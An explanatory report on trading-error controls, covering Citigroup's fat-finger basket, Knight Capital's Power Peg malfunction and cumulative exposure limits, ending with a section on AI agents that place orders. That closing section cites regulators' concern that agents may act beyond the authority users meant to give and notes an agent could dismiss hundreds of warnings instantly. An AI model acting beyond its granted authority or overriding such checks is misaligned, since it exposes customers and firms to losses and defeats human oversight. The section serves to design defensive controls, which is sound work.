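The trader's own check had already failed because market data was missing. The field the trader used to confirm the basket's value normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. When the price feed was unavailable, the software used −1 as the price, so the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. This looks like a shared fault, since the missing data made both the value field and the warning about the total useless. A system that failed closed would have refused the basket when it couldn't calculate the value.

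A final confirmation window showed the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The total was more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended, so displaying a number clearly isn't always enough to stop an error. A better check would have been a cross-check that asked the trader to type the intended total again and blocked the basket if the two figures differed. A trader who had the wrong amount in mind would still pass it.

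Traders also had reasons to ignore these pop-ups. In November 2020, another trader on the desk closed one that correctly warned of a problem with price limits, and explained that traders often saw it because of market data issues. *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the design may have trained people to click through warnings.

Soft warnings are still useful because a hard block must allow the largest legitimate trade. The $4 billion limit is 69 times the basket the trader intended, so a tenfold typing error would produce a $580 million basket and pass it. Only the $100 million warning would cover that mistake. A company could check whether such warnings work by recording how often traders override them and how often they were right to. Citigroup's internal auditors reported in August 2020 that nobody was monitoring overrides in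 this system.

A hard block can also be weaker than it looks if the people it restrains can change its limit. In a different Citigroup system, which quoted prices to clients, traders changed the maximum trade size about 985 times in 14 months without the approval that company policy required. The PRA says the traders didn't know they needed approval.

### Knight Capital: a fault after the checks

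Citigroup's error was a single huge instruction, whereas software at Knight Capital, a US broker, multiplied small, correct orders. The account below comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight's order router received "parent" orders from customers and divided them into smaller "child" orders for the market. An old function called Power Peg had also done this, and a counter stopped it once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

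In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August with the switch on, seven servers ran the new code correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, whose counter no longer worked, so it kept sending child orders after filling the parent order.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short $3.15 billion of shares, which it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

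Knight had checks against erroneous orders in several systems, but they came before the router. They tested the 212 parent orders, which were fine. The router had a price cap, but it didn't apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened. Nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. If a customer asks for 1,000 shares, a program can add up the child orders and stop at 1,000 without any information about the market. To catch this kind of fault, a post-check has to come after the last component that can change or repeat the action.

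Knight also had no automatic firm-wide capital limit. The unwanted positions accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second, and an automatic firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 40 seconds. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them.

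Staff also had an earlier clue in the 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" that an internal system sent between about 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Airbus's return to older software was safer because that version had a known record with the same aircraft, while Knight's old code had been unused for nine years and its counter no longer worked.

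The market access rule had applied for about a year by then. In its review, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

### Small orders that add up

A limit on each order can't control a total that builds up over many orders. The SEC's 2010 release gives an example in which a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. Each order is worth only $6,000, but after two minutes the algorithm has sent 120,000 of them, worth $720 million.

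A cumulative limit rejects a new order if

E + q × p > L,

where E is the value of the orders already counted, q is the number of shares in the new order, p is their price and L is the limit. The table applies different checks to the SEC's example.

| Check | Orders sent in two minutes | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most $1 million per order | 120,000 | $720 million |
| At most $10,000 per order | 120,000 | $720 million |
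| At most 100 orders per second | 12,000 | $72 million |
| At most $10 million in total | 1,666 | just under $10 million |

Making the per-order limit a hundred times stricter does not help here. A rate limit helps, but the total still grows until somebody intervenes. The cumulative limit stops the algorithm in less than two seconds.

If the software calculates E by subtracting sales from purchases, large positions in different stocks can cancel out. Knight's net position was about $350 million, while its purchases and short sales together came to $6.65 billion. The larger figure is the better measure of this danger, because gains on the stocks Knight bought may not offset losses on the stocks it sold short.

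The SEC also requires brokers to count orders toward the limit when they send them, before they trade. Several firms objected that some strategies cancel most of their orders, so counting all of them exaggerates the risk. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount orders using a model of how many will trade. This is reasonable on a normal day but can fail in a malfunction. If only 5% of orders usually trade, a $10 million limit would allow $200 million of orders. If a fault then made every order trade, the exposure would be 20 times the limit.

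A cumulative check can also stop working without anybody noticing. In May 2021 a Citigroup system sent an exchange 1,066,493 child orders for one stock, at about 600 a second. Earlier that year engineers had switched off a check because another system already performed it. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the checks on duplicate orders, volume and price. Citigroup's monitoring staff received no alerts, because a disabled check was supposed to generate them, and the exchange spotted the problem instead. Regularly sending a harmless test order that the check should reject would reveal this kind of failure.

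Cumulative limits also block some legitimate orders. If a limit blocks the second half of a trade meant to offset a risk, the firm keeps the risk. Firms therefore raise limits on busy days and may forget to lower them again, as Citigroup did with its 15% threshold. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry body that oversees US brokers, recommends documenting the reasons for each change and making sure that temporary changes are reversed. Software could reverse them automatically if every temporary limit had an expiry date.

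### Guidance on AI agents that place orders

Rule 15c3-5 applies to orders sent under a broker's identity, whether a person, a conventional algorithm or a language model produced them. UK rules cover any algorithm that decides details of an order, such as its timing or price, with little or no human involvement. The UK rules require pre-trade limits and a way to cancel all outstanding orders at once. An AI agent trading through a regulated firm should therefore face the same hard limits as other software. But Rule 15c3-5 doesn't cover payments, so an agent that can move a customer's money needs separate controls.

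Recent US guidance is more cautious about giving agents this access at all. In its report for 2026, FINRA warned that agents may act without human approval and beyond the authority a user meant to give them. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. A trader would normally know that nobody on the desk sells $444 billion of shares in a morning, but an agent might need a rule to block such an order.

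In its next report, published on 7 December 2026, FINRA suggests keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether, keeping detailed activity logs, and establishing clear authority to shut agents down (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). Firms may choose other practices. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

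Some brokers are moving in the opposite direction. In June 2026, Democratic members of a US House committee asked the SEC for its view of AI agents that trade on platforms for ordinary investors, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. They raised concerns about investor protection and accountability, including that of the AI's developers. The SEC doesn't seem to have issued a rule specifically for such agents.

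Firms that let agents place orders will have to reconsider soft warnings, which are designed for a person who might stop and think. An agent could dismiss 711 warnings in a fraction of a second, and if it had confused units with dollars, it might misread the warnings in the same way. It is safer to treat each soft warning as a hard block for the agent and let only a person release the order. That person would need to see the total value of the basket first, beside the amount the customer asked for, with the individual warnings underneath.
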